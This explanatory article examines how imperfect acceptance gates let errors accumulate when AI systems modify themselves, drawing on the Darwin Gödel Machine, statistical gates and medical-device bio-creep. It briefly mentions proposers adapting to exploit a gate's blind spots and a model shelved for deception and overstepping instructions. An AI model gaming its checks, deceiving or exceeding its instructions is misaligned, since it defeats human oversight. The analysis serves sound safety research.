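# Accumulating error when an AI system's changes to itself are accepted by an imperfect safety test

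## What a gate on self-modification does and how it can err

A self-modifying AI system changes parts of itself, then keeps working and making further changes with those parts altered. The parts can be its written instructions, its tools, its program code or the numerical weights of its central model. A gate is the rule that accepts or rejects each proposed change before it takes effect. Most gates in use today run the changed version on a set of test tasks and look at the score. A score from a limited number of tasks only estimates how good the version is, so a gate will sometimes accept a change that makes the system worse. One such mistake may do little harm, but the mistakes can add up when a system tries hundreds of changes, because each harmful change the gate accepts becomes part of the version that writes the next one.

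### The loop

In each round of the loop, a proposer, often the system itself, studies how the current version has performed and writes a change. Applying the change to the version in use, called the incumbent, produces a candidate. The gate compares the two, usually by their results on test tasks. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate becomes the new incumbent; otherwise the old one stays. Either outcome counts as one attempt, and the next attempt starts from the version that was kept.

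*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents the agent at step k as a pair A_k = (M, C_k), where M is a language model that never changes and C_k is the software around it. A modification c turns A_k into the candidate A_k ⊕ c. If the gate accepts the candidate, it becomes A_{k+1}. Otherwise, A_{k+1} = A_k.

Ordinary software updates go through tests too, but here the current AI system helps write its successor, so a bad change that passes the test can damage the process that might have repaired it.

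### From proofs to test scores

Speculation about machines that design better machines goes back at least to Good in 1966, according to *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026). Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) gave the first rigorous design for a gate. The gate was extremely strict, since the program could rewrite any part of its own code but only after proving that the rewrite was useful.

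The program starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, whatever its designer knows about the environment, and a utility function that scores success and accounts for the computing resources used. It generates replacement programs, each paired with an attempted proof, until one proof shows that switching to the replacement now gives higher expected utility than keeping the current code. Keeping the current code includes continuing to search, so the proof must show that switching now is better than waiting for any alternative the searcher might find later. This is why Schmidhuber could call such a rewrite globally optimal.

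If the axioms are true, this gate never accepts a change that lowers expected utility, but it does reject some good ones. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber concluded that the machine must ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, and that a machine with limited time and memory must also ignore any whose benefit it cannot prove within those limits.

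For present-day systems, that second restriction rules out nearly everything. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding an extra testing tool to a coding agent, a language model set up to read, write and run code. The tool would be expected to help, but a tool tuned for one set-up may confuse the agent in another, and nobody can derive from first principles which will happen. The Gödel machine's formalism allows for probabilities, as *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out, but in practice researchers lack an adequate model of a complex learning system and a proof to go with it.

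So Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with an experiment. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, edits its own code and then takes a coding benchmark, a fixed set of automatically marked programming tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places in the same line of work, guides its search by how productive a whole branch of descendants is. In Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the procedure that makes the modifications can itself be modified. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026) proposes choosing which changes to keep by inspecting how they work, without using task scores, so its gate is a judgement about code instead of a measurement.

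### What the systems of 2025 and 2026 change

Most of these systems change the harness and leave the model's weights alone. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines a harness as the software layer that turns a language model into an agent that can carry out long tasks, by giving it tools, memory, permission boundaries, feedback and a loop to work in.

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how much an AI system can change about itself without changing its underlying model. Its first agent had two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. Over 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, the system gave itself an editor that could show selected lines and replace particular strings. It also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose among them. The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which consists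 of repairs to real Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

Testing every agent on every task would have cost too much, so Zhang and colleagues tested in stages. They first gave each new agent 10 tasks, then gave 50 more to the agents that could still edit code. On SWE-bench, they then measured an agent's score on 200 tasks if it had solved over 40% of the first 60 and ranked in the archive's top two.

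The gate in this system consists of two decisions. The first is whether to add a new agent to the archive, which requires only that the agent compile and still be able to edit code. The second is which archived agent will produce the next one. High scorers are more likely to be chosen, but every agent keeps some chance. Zhang and colleagues had a reason for this leniency, because the ancestors of their best SWE-bench agent included two that scored below their own parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A gate that required a higher score every time would have cut off that line of descent. When they removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, one poor change made later improvement harder.

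This is a fair argument for keeping weak variants during a search inside a sandbox. People still have to decide which agent to put to work at the end of the run, and they can apply a strict gate then even if the search was lenient.

Some systems do change weights. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) includes updates to model parameters in its definition of the field. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, defines the gate for this case as a lightweight filter on proposed parameter changes, used in place of a safety check that takes too many resources to run each time. Laboratories also gate whole model releases. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company considered too deceptive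 and too ready to go beyond its instructions.

### The greedy gate

The simplest empirical rule, and by far the most common, is to keep a change if the score went up. Under this rule, which *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) calls greedy acceptance, the system replaces the incumbent c with a candidate c′ if and only if ŝ(c′) > ŝ(c), where ŝ is accuracy on a small test set reused at every attempt. This score is only an estimate of what matters, which is the true accuracy s over all the tasks the system might meet.

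*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a system that uses a rule much like this one. The best version so far produces the next one, where "best" combines benchmark score, running cost and time. One of the benchmarks was a fixed set of 50 SWE-bench questions, and three consecutive versions near the end of the run scored 44%, 27% and 53% on it. Some of that variation must reflect real differences between the versions. But a score of about 45% on 50 questions has a standard error of roughly 7 percentage points, so a good part of the variation could be luck, and the rule can't distinguish the two.

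Other systems require more than a higher score. Cai and colleagues worry that a change written to fix failures may break things that used to work, and they describe several safeguards. HarnessX checks for losses on tasks the agent had already solved. Self-Harness requires the total to rise on at least one of two task sets and to fall on neither. MOSS, designed for agents in production, asks the user for approval and can roll an update back if the new version fails its health checks. These rules use more of the evidence than the greedy gate does, but a rule that takes its scores at face value can still err by chance, however many scores it uses.

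### Two ways to be wrong

A gate can accept a harmful candidate, which is a false acceptance, or reject a real improvement. The probability that it accepts a real improvement is its power, so a gate with 60% power rejects four real improvements in ten. Power is higher for larger improvements because they are easier to detect.

A small calculation shows the tradeoff between the errors. Suppose the incumbent and the candidate take the same 40 questions and get the same result on 30 of them, both right or both wrong. The greedy gate accepts the candidate if it correctly answers at least 6 of the 10 disputed questions. Assume that results on these questions are independent, and that a harmful candidate answers each one correctly with probability 0.4, a candidate with no effect with probability 0.5, and an improvement with probability 0.6. The table gives each candidate's chance of acceptance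 under the greedy rule and some alternatives.

| Rule | Harmful change | No effect | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: wins 6 or more of 10 | 17% | 38% | 63% |
| Stricter: wins 8 or more of 10 | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| More data: wins 59 or more of 100 | under 0.1% | 4% | 62% |
| Reject everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The greedy gate accepts one harmful change in six and more than a third of the changes that do nothing. ZayxShawn's experiments also found greedy gates accepting many changes of both kinds. Requiring 8 wins nearly eliminates the harmful changes, but it also rejects five improvements out of six. With the same ten questions, any threshold that makes it harder for bad changes to pass by luck also makes it harder for good ones to pass on merit. More evidence eases this trade-off. With 100 disputed questions, the gate can be stricter than the greedy rule towards bad changes and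 about as generous to good ones, but it requires ten times as much testing.

The gate in the last row of the table rejects every change, so it never makes a false acceptance, but the system never improves. Wu and colleagues tested this rule on a program that approximates integrals, where each change made the program's grid finer or coarser. With every change rejected, the program still solved 47% of its tasks to the required accuracy, the same as at the start. A gate that required statistical evidence raised the average to about 78% and, in 2,000 runs, accepted no change that failed to improve the program. Scrivens's definition includes a condition on power as well as one on risk, because a gate that rejects everything trivially satisfies the risk condition. Knowing that a gate has made no false acceptances is therefore of little use without also knowing how many improvements it accepted.

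### Putting the burden of proof on the candidate

A hypothesis test is the standard statistical tool for deciding where to set the bar for acceptance. It starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the tester tries to disprove. For a gate, the null hypothesis is that the candidate is harmful. The tester calculates the probability that a harmful candidate would, by luck alone, do at least as well in the comparison as this one did. If that probability is no higher than a threshold the designer set in advance, the gate rejects the null hypothesis and accepts the candidate. The threshold is called the level, written α_k for attempt number k. It is the largest probability of false acceptance that the gate allows at that attempt, given that the candidate is harmful.

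Barely harmful candidates are the hardest to catch, so testers calculate the chance of acceptance for the borderline case, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent. The middle column of the table shows this case, in which each disputed question is a coin toss. By this measure, the 8-of-10 rule is a test at a significance level of about 5%, which is customary, and the greedy gate is a test at 38%, much higher than testers would normally choose. ZayxShawn and Wu et al. both make "no improvement" the null hypothesis, so accepting a change with no effect also counts as an error.

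The gate rejects a candidate unless the data show that it does no harm, so scarce data leave the incumbent in place. If the gate instead accepted any candidate not shown to be harmful, a small test set would let almost anything through, because small test sets rarely show anything clearly.

Wu and colleagues ran a gate of this kind on an image classifier whose weights changed. They trained it, then trained three copies further with different learning rates (how much each training step adjusts the weights), and picked the copy that did best on development images. They then tested that candidate and the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool. Only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the incumbent on 954, and the gate accepted the candidate.

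Three more copies, trained from the accepted version, produced a second candidate. It beat the incumbent by 0.43 percentage points on the development images, so a greedy gate using those images would have accepted it. On 25,000 fresh draws, its tally against the incumbent was 401 to 405. A candidate with no effect would do at least that well more than half the time, so the gate rejected it for lack of good evidence of a gain. On a further set of images, which played no part in the decision, the candidate scored 77.39% against the incumbent's 77.35%, so the rejection does not mean that it was harmful.

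A gate with a level of 5% accepts, on average, at most 5% of the harmful changes proposed to it. The level is often misread as the share of accepted changes that are harmful, which can be much higher. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates are harmful and 10 are real improvements, and the gate passes 5% of the harmful ones and half of the improvements. On average it accepts 4.5 harmful changes and 5 good ones, so nearly half of the accepted changes are harmful even though the gate has kept to its level. This share depends on what the proposer supplies, and it will tend to rise as a system uses up its easy improvements.

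## Working out how the risk grows with the number of changes

A level limits the error in a single decision, but a self-modifying system puts one candidate after another to its gate. The simplest case is a run in which every candidate is harmful, each has the same probability a of passing, and one result has no bearing on the next. The gate rejects the first candidate with probability 1 − a, the first two with probability (1 − a)², and all K with probability (1 − a)^K. The chance of at least one false acceptance is therefore

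1 − (1 − a)^K.

At a = 1%, this comes to about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. The table includes other rates.

| False-acceptance rate a | 10 harmful candidates | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

The expected number of false acceptances is aK. When a is small, the chance of at least one is close to 1 − e^(−aK), so it depends almost entirely on that product. A hundred attempts at 1% and a thousand at 0.1% both give an average of one false acceptance and about a 63% chance of at least one. A designer who wants at most a 5% chance of any false acceptance over 500 harmful candidates needs a rate of about 0.01%, roughly 500 times stricter than the customary 5% level.

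The 40-question gates described earlier do badly by this measure. The greedy rule passed 17% of harmful changes, so it has an 84% chance of accepting at least one if it tests ten. The 8-of-10 rule passed only 1.2%, but it still has a 71% chance of accepting at least one if it tests a hundred.

These figures use the gate's actual error rate. Using the test's significance level instead gives the worst case, and the actual rate can be much lower. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each, in which an average of 55% of proposals were harmful or had no effect, so accepting one would be an error. Candidates had to pass a quick screen of four observations before being tested at the 5% level. About six of the harmful or useless candidates in each run would pass the screen. If the test then accepted 5% of them, roughly 27% of runs would contain an error, but under 4% of the simulated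 runs did. This is partly because their test limits the error rate for any number of looks at the data, but they looked at most three times.

The risk per month also rises when changes arrive faster, even if the gate stays the same. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It measures progress rather than the number of changes, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned that algorithmic improvements must be accumulating perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall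 pace. If the number of harmful proposals reaching a gate rose by the same factor, a 10% yearly chance of at least one false acceptance would become 23% to 27%.

### How often harmful candidates arrive

Usually, only some of the proposed changes are harmful. If a share h of them is harmful and the test accepts a harmful change with probability a, each attempt has probability ha of ending in a false acceptance. The probability of at least one false acceptance in K attempts is then 1 − (1 − ha)^K.

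Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes, of which 100 are harmful and 900 are real improvements, and its gate has a false-acceptance rate of 5% and a power of 80%. On average, the gate accepts 5 harmful changes and 720 improvements. Harmful changes make up less than 1% of accepted changes, but the chance of accepting at least one during the run is over 99%.

The harmful share of accepted changes stays small because most proposed changes are good and the gate accepts good changes at a higher rate than harmful ones. With p for power, this share is roughly ha / (ha + (1 − h)p). It doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so it remains at 0.7% however long the run lasts. The expected number of harmful changes accepted is haK, which grows with every attempt and reaches about 50 after 10,000 proposals. Checking a few accepted changes would probably not reveal the problem, since an auditor who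 picked 20 at random would find nothing wrong 87% of the time.

Regulators of medical software face the same choice between a count and a share. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies rules for approving successive updates to a diagnostic program without a fresh review each time. It allows for the possibility that manufacturers propose updates that make the program worse, and defines two measures of error across the whole sequence, one based on the expected number of bad approvals and the other on ratios. A ratio suits a system in which many good updates can make up for a few bad ones. The count is safer when a single bad update could do intolerable harm, because the probability of at least one bad approval is at most the expected number of them.

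As improvements run out, both the number of harmful changes accepted and their share of acceptances rise. If half of the 1,000 proposals were harmful, the same gate would let in 25 harmful changes, making up 6% of acceptances. ZayxShawn tested the extreme case, in which small language models edited their own instructions and no large improvement was available. The greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and an audit on fresh problems found no gain for 72% to 100% of them.

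### When errors are not independent

Successive candidates often come from one proposer, share most of their code and face the same test questions, so independence is a doubtful assumption. The union bound does without it. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities:

P(at least one false acceptance) ≤ a_1 + a_2 + … + a_K.

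The inequality holds because the sum counts a run with three errors three times, while the left side counts it once. For 10 harmful candidates, each with a 1% chance of passing the test, the bound is 10%, against 9.6% under independence. For 100 such candidates the bound is 100%, which rules nothing out. The bound is informative only when the sum is small, but a careful designer wants a small sum anyway. With 500 candidates at 0.01% each, the bound is 5%, and assuming independence would lower it only to 4.9%.

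Wu and colleagues prove the run-level guarantee for their gate this way. They require that, at each attempt k, a harmful candidate passes with probability at most α_k, given everything that has happened in the run so far, and that these levels add up to no more than the error budget B. A designer can divide B among the attempts in many ways. The chance of at least one false acceptance in the run is then at most B, for any mixture of good and bad candidates and however the proposer uses earlier results. Every attempt uses its full level α_k of the budget whether or not the candidate is harmful, so the guarantee doesn't require an estimate of h.

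A gate with a 1% false-acceptance rate accepts, on average, one of every 100 harmful candidates, but the chance of accepting many depends on whether its errors are independent. Suppose 100 harmful candidates all weaken a permission check. If the gate errs independently on each, the chance that it accepts at least one is 63%, and the chance that it accepts five or more is about 0.3%. Now suppose the gate has a 1% chance of missing the whole class, perhaps because none of its test tasks involves permissions, and otherwise rejects every candidate. The chance of any false acceptance falls to 1%, but if the gate accepts one candidate, it accepts all 100.

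A gate could also skip one randomly chosen candidate in every hundred and judge the rest correctly. Each harmful candidate would again have a 1% chance of passing, but if all hundred were harmful, exactly one would be certain to get in. A designer who knows only that the rate is 1% for each of 100 candidates can conclude only that the chance of at least one error is between 1% and 100%.

Whether a shared blind spot is better or worse than scattered errors depends on how many bad changes the system can tolerate. If one weakened permission check would be a disaster, the blind spot is much better, because the chance of disaster is 1% rather than 63%. If the system can tolerate a few such changes but not dozens, scattered errors are safer. Testing the gate with a single planted candidate would expose the blind spot, but only if the testers know which class of change to plant. Measuring an independent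 1% error rate takes hundreds of planted candidates.

A shared blind spot also violates the condition in Wu and colleagues' proof. Before the run, a harmful candidate has a 1% chance of passing. Once one has passed, the gate must have the blind spot, so the next harmful candidate is certain to pass too. The union bound still holds for the original probabilities, but the chance of passing given earlier results does not stay within 1% at every attempt.

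The proposer can make this worse by learning which changes the gate accepts. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies a formal model in which proposed updates are programs that may refer to themselves. It proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can guarantee both that it never accepts a non-improvement and that it never rejects a real improvement. The paper calls this failure "structural rather than statistical" because it comes partly from the proposer's ability to adapt to the evaluator, and hiding the gate from the proposer does not remove it. The theorem concerns unrestricted programs. When the evaluation and the number of proposals both have fixed limits, exhaustive checking restores the guarantees, though only for the score that the gate measures. The theorem gives no error rate for a practical gate, but if a proposer finds a kind of change that the gate wrongly accepts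 and keeps proposing it, the 100 candidates in the example could become 1,000.

### Error rates that fall over time

If errors are independent and harmful candidates keep coming, any constant rate of false acceptance above zero makes a false acceptance certain in the long run. But Wu and colleagues point out that an imperfect gate does not have to fail eventually, because it can become stricter as the run goes on.

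How quickly it does so makes all the difference. Suppose that a gate's false-acceptance rate at attempt k is 1/(k + 1), so that the rates run 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If every candidate is harmful and errors are independent, the chance of no error in the first K attempts is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × K/(K + 1) = 1/(K + 1).

This is 1% after 100 attempts and keeps falling towards zero. If the rate is 1/(k + 1)² instead, giving 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the same product is (K + 2) / (2(K + 1)). That is 50.5% after 100 attempts, and it never falls below 50%, however many follow. Both sets of rates approach zero, but the first has an infinite sum, while the second adds up to about 0.645.

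When errors are independent and every false-acceptance rate is below 100%, the chance of never making a false acceptance is above zero exactly when the sum of the rates is finite. The stricter gate is also less likely to accept good changes.

When the sum of the rates is finite, the number of false acceptances is also finite with probability one, even if the false acceptances are not independent. This is the Borel–Cantelli lemma. It holds because the sum of the rates is the expected number of false acceptances, which would be infinite if there were any positive probability of infinitely many.

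These two results are easy to confuse, and Scrivens does so in one place. In his introduction, he correctly writes that a finite sum of error rates leaves a positive probability of never accepting an unsafe change. In his formal definition, however, he calls the resulting system "almost surely safe", which in probability theory means safe with probability one. The stricter gate in the example has a finite sum and still has a 50% chance of making at least one false acceptance. In one calculation, Scrivens sets the total risk at 1.0 over a million steps. If every candidate were unsafe and the gate spread that risk evenly over independent decisions, it would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one unsafe change. Even one may be too many, and the theorem guarantees only that unsafe acceptances almost surely stop eventually, without specifying when.

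The first result can fail in either direction when errors are dependent. The gate with a 1% chance of a permanent blind spot has a 1% error rate at every attempt, so its rates have an infinite sum, yet it has a 99% chance of never erring. The gate that leaves one of 100 candidates unchecked has error rates that add up to exactly 1, and it is certain to err if all 100 are harmful. The union bound helps only when the rates add up to less than 1, in which case the chance of never erring is at least 1 minus their sum.

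### From counting errors to adding up damage

All of these formulas count every false acceptance equally. To calculate expected damage, a designer has to multiply the probability of each harmful acceptance by the loss it causes and add up the results.

In the run of 1,000 proposals, suppose that each of the 5 harmful changes lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and each of the 720 improvements raises it by 0.05. The harmful changes then remove 1 point in total, while the improvements add 36. Few designers would make the gate much stricter to save that one point. Small losses become serious when there are enough of them, and a gate that tolerates a small loss from each candidate can let them accumulate without making any error by its own definition. But if one of the 5 harmful changes deletes the code that restores earlier versions, the harm has little to do with accuracy, and averaging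 over the five changes hides it. Wu and colleagues note that their guarantee does not bound catastrophic losses of this kind. It limits how often the gate accepts a change that fails to improve the measured score, regardless of how much harm that change later does.

In experiments, the number of harmful changes accepted has been a poor guide to the damage. In another of ZayxShawn's tests, language models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters solved school mathematics problems under editable instructions. One instruction was deliberately harmful, so removing it gave a large real gain. On the smaller model, the greedy gate accepted an average of 3.4 changes per run, and a third of them were harmful, but the final gain was 57 percentage points, the same as with a gate that required statistical evidence. On the larger model, only a tenth of the accepted changes were harmful, but the average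 gain was 54 points with the greedy gate and 74 with the statistical one, because in some greedy-gate runs a harmful change caused a large drop. Each average comes from only five runs, so the 20-point gap could be chance, but the greedy gate's results also varied far more from run to run.

A high error probability can do little harm, as it did in Wu and colleagues' program for approximating integrals. When the program adopted any change that looked better on eight sampled tasks, 76.5% of the runs included at least one harmful acceptance. These runs still ended with 75.8% of tasks solved on average, about two percentage points fewer than under the gate with an error budget, which needed about nine times as many evaluations. Each proposal moved the program one or two settings up or down a short list, so a later change could easily reverse a bad one.

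In the simulation with 40 rounds, a stricter gate that spread a 5% error budget over the whole run, instead of using a 5% level for each test, reduced the share of runs with an error from between 3.4% and 4.0% to 0.2% or less. Nearly all of that reduction came from rejecting changes that had no effect. The stricter gate prevented little harm because the gate with a 5% level for each test had accepted a harmful change in at most one of the 2,000 runs in each setting. The stricter gate also missed more improvements.

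A change that does no immediate harm when the gate accepts it may still affect the proposer and make later candidates worse. Wu and colleagues included a mild form of this in some of their simulations by making large improvements more likely when the system was already doing well. A system at its starting score had a 25% chance of proposing one, and a single harmful change would lower that to 23%. Their gates accepted almost no harmful changes, so the simulations mostly showed early improvements leading to more improvements. They also note that restoring an earlier version may not recover the resources used in the meantime or the opportunities that another path would have offered.

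Such feedback can quickly push harmful acceptances above the earlier estimate. In a simple model, 10% of proposals are again harmful at first and the gate accepts 5% of harmful proposals, but each one accepted raises the harmful share of later proposals by one percentage point. The expected number of harmful acceptances is then 6.5 after 1,000 attempts, 17 after 2,000 and 35 after 3,000, compared with 5, 10 and 15 without feedback, even though the gate's accuracy never changes. By 3,000 attempts, a forecast based on the original 10% would be too low by more than half. A budget that treats every candidate as harmful would still hold, provided the gate's false-acceptance rate stayed at or below 5% on every attempt.

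## Deciding what counts as harm and which version to compare with

A system can get much worse even if its gate never makes an error. Suppose a system solves 70% of its tasks, and its gate counts a candidate as harmful only if it is more than 1 percentage point worse than the incumbent. A designer might tolerate a loss of up to 1 point because many useful changes, such as ones that make the system cheaper to run, slightly reduce accuracy. If 20 accepted candidates in a row are each exactly 1 point worse than the version before, the system ends up solving 50% of its tasks. A perfect test would have accepted all 20, because none was harmful by the gate's definition.

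The 1 point in this example is a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance that still counts as acceptable. Write m for the margin and s_k for the system's true score after k accepted changes. If the gate compares each candidate with the latest version, it guarantees only that s_k ≥ s_{k−1} − m, so after K accepted changes the score could be as low as s_0 − Km. If it compares each candidate with the original version instead, it guarantees that s_K ≥ s_0 − m for any K, so the score in the example could fall no lower than 69%.

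The original version becomes a weak standard once the system has improved. If the score has risen from 70% to 85%, a candidate that scores 69% still passes, so a single change can undo all the progress. To prevent this, the gate can compare each candidate with every version accepted so far. The score then never falls more than m below the best accepted score, so a system that has reached 85% stays at 84% or above.

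### Bio-creep in drug trials

Medical statisticians ran into this problem before software developers did. When an effective treatment for a serious disease exists, it may be unethical to give patients a placebo, so researchers try to show that a new drug is not worse than the standard one by more than a margin. D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003), in *Non-inferiority trials*, described "biocreep", in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator for the next trial, and so on until the comparators are no better than a placebo. Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, also used the term "bio-creep" and warned that two or three generations of such trials with a generous margin could bring ineffective drugs to market.

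Fleming's example is an antibiotic trial in which the standard drug cures 80% of patients. With a margin of 15 percentage points and 300 patients, a new drug can pass even if its cure rate in the trial is 5.9 points lower. A drug that is truly 10 points worse, leaving 30% of patients uncured instead of 20%, has an 18% chance of passing. Passing it would not be an error by the trial's definition, because 10 points is within the margin. Narrowing the margin to 10 points would require 672 patients to keep the same chance of passing a drug that is as good as the standard.

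Drugs for fungal infections nearly went through the whole sequence. The first was approved in the 1970s with only small trials, which gave no reliable evidence of benefit. The second had the same 49% success rate as the first. The third, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, against 30.1% for the second. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 12 points worse to 0.1 points worse, which would have satisfied a 15-point margin. An advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged the evidence inadequate in 2001, but Fleming pointed out that if the FDA had approved voriconazole under a lenient margin, a fourth drug could have qualified even if it was somewhat worse than voriconazole.

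D'Agostino and colleagues thought that always using the best available treatment as the comparator would easily solve bio-creep. But *A victim of its own progress* (2026) still describes it as a real risk for migraine drugs, and recommends basing margins partly on the comparator's original trials against placebo.

The remedy is easier to apply to software than to drugs, since a developer can keep every old version and run it on the same tasks as the candidate. Identifying the best old version is harder, because the one with the highest recorded score was probably helped by luck, especially if there are many versions. The developer can avoid picking one by comparing the candidate with all of them.

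### When better on one measure means worse on another

Feng and colleagues studied how the choice of comparison affects updates to diagnostic software. They measured each version by its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. Improving one often worsens the other, because a program that flags more people detects more illness but also raises more false alarms.

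They call an update from version f to version f′ acceptable if it meets two conditions. With m_i for performance on measure i and ε_i for the margin on that measure, the conditions are

m_i(f′) ≥ m_i(f) − ε_i for every measure, and

m_i(f′) > m_i(f) for at least one.

The second condition excludes updates that improve nothing. Feng and colleagues wanted it because manufacturers have sometimes changed products for commercial reasons, such as extending a patent or making it harder for competitors to compare their products with one that keeps changing.

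These definitions produce an "acceptability graph", in which each version is a point and an arrow runs from f to f′ if the update is acceptable. Two acceptable updates in a row can produce an overall change that is not acceptable. With a margin of 5 points on both measures, a program with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity may change to one with 82% and 76%, and that program may change to one with 78% and 78%. Each update raises one measure by 2 points and lowers the other by 4. The final version is worse than the first on both measures, so no arrow runs from the first to the final version.

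If the margin is zero, the comparisons are transitive, so this kind of decline is impossible. But the gate then accepts a candidate only with proof that it loses nothing on any measure. A candidate that raises sensitivity and leaves specificity unchanged would pass a 5% test on specificity only about 5% of the time, however many patients took part. A margin above zero lets such candidates through, and the amount of harm it can allow then depends on which version they are compared with.

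### Simulating a gradual decline

Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer that keeps submitting updates. They ran each scenario 50 times, with a margin of 5 points on each measure. In the first scenario, every proposal was 2.5 points worse than the approved version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next, so two updates in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

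One policy compared each proposal only with the latest approved version, and another only with the first version, both at a significance level of 5%. According to the paper, someone could defend the first-version policy on the ground that current law requires a device only to outperform care without it. A third policy compared each proposal with all earlier approved versions and used stricter levels, set to limit the expected number of bad approvals over a moving time window. An approval was bad if the new version was unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version.

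In the second scenario, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average number of bad approvals in the worst 15-step window, and the sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

| Compared with | Gradual decline: bad approvals | Final sensitivity | Alternating: bad approvals | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
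| Latest version only | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% |
| First version only | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.30 | 74.9% |
| All earlier approved versions | 0 | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% |
| No updates allowed | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |

During the gradual decline, the latest-version policy approved about nine updates per run and lost about 7 points on each measure, more than the full margin. The other two testing policies approved about one update and lost about 1 point.

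The first-version policy failed in the alternating scenario. Once the program was well ahead of its original version, almost any proposal could pass, and the policy approved about 42 updates, many of which made the program worse. The latest-version policy did well in this scenario, probably because the declining proposals were worse on both measures and so failed against the latest version too. But it is vulnerable to proposals that make a small gain on one measure and a larger loss on another. A self-modifying system could easily produce many of these without any intent to exploit the gate, for example by repeatedly making itself faster but less accurate and then recovering only part of the lost accuracy.

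Only the policy that used all earlier versions avoided serious decline in both scenarios.

### The cost in missed improvements

Two other scenarios measured how much improvement each policy gave up. In one, the manufacturer retrained the same kind of model on a growing set of patient data, and performance rose quickly and then levelled off. In the other, each proposal was 4 points better than the approved version on both measures. The table gives sensitivity averaged over the whole run, so a policy scores lower if it delays good updates.

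| Compared with | Growing data | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (approve every update) | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| First version only | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Latest version only | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| All earlier approved versions | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| No updates allowed | 57.4% | 68.2% |

Comparing with all earlier versions scored 1.5 to 1.8 points lower than comparing with only the latest. Most of the gap came from delay, since the final versions under the two policies were within half a point of each other. For the last scenario, the paper's text reports a 4% difference in final performance between the latest-version policy and a close variant of the all-versions policy, but its results table lists both at 80.2%.

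These figures do not isolate the effect of the comparison, because the all-versions policy also tested at stricter levels. Feng and colleagues say the latest-version policy finished slightly ahead in the alternating scenario because of the all-versions policy's stricter levels.

The extra comparisons do not themselves require stricter levels. A candidate that is unacceptable compared with some earlier version has to pass the test against that version to be accepted, and its chance of passing is at most that test's level. The extra comparisons do reduce power, because a good candidate has to pass every test. With ten independent comparisons, each with 90% power, it would pass them all only 35% of the time. The loss is usually smaller in practice, because every comparison uses the candidate's own results and the candidate will easily beat versions that the system has long since improved on.

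A more lasting cost arises when the system has to trade one measure for another. A candidate must come within the margin of the best sensitivity and the best specificity that any accepted version has reached, even if no single version had both. Consider a program that moves through these versions, again with margins of 5 points:

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% |
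| B | 76% | 90% |
| C | 85% | 86% |
| D | 95% | 82% |

Each version is acceptable compared with the one before. A gate that compares only with the latest version accepts D, which beats A on both measures. A gate that compares with all earlier versions rejects D because D's specificity is 8 points below B's. If missed illness matters more than false alarms, rejecting D is a serious loss. A designer who expects such trade-offs may prefer to combine the measures into one score with agreed weights.

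Comparing only with the latest version is still hard to justify for a system that proposes hundreds of small changes. In the simulations, the safer comparison lowered average performance by less than 2 points, while the latest-version policy lost 7 points in about nine updates.

### Gains that hide losses

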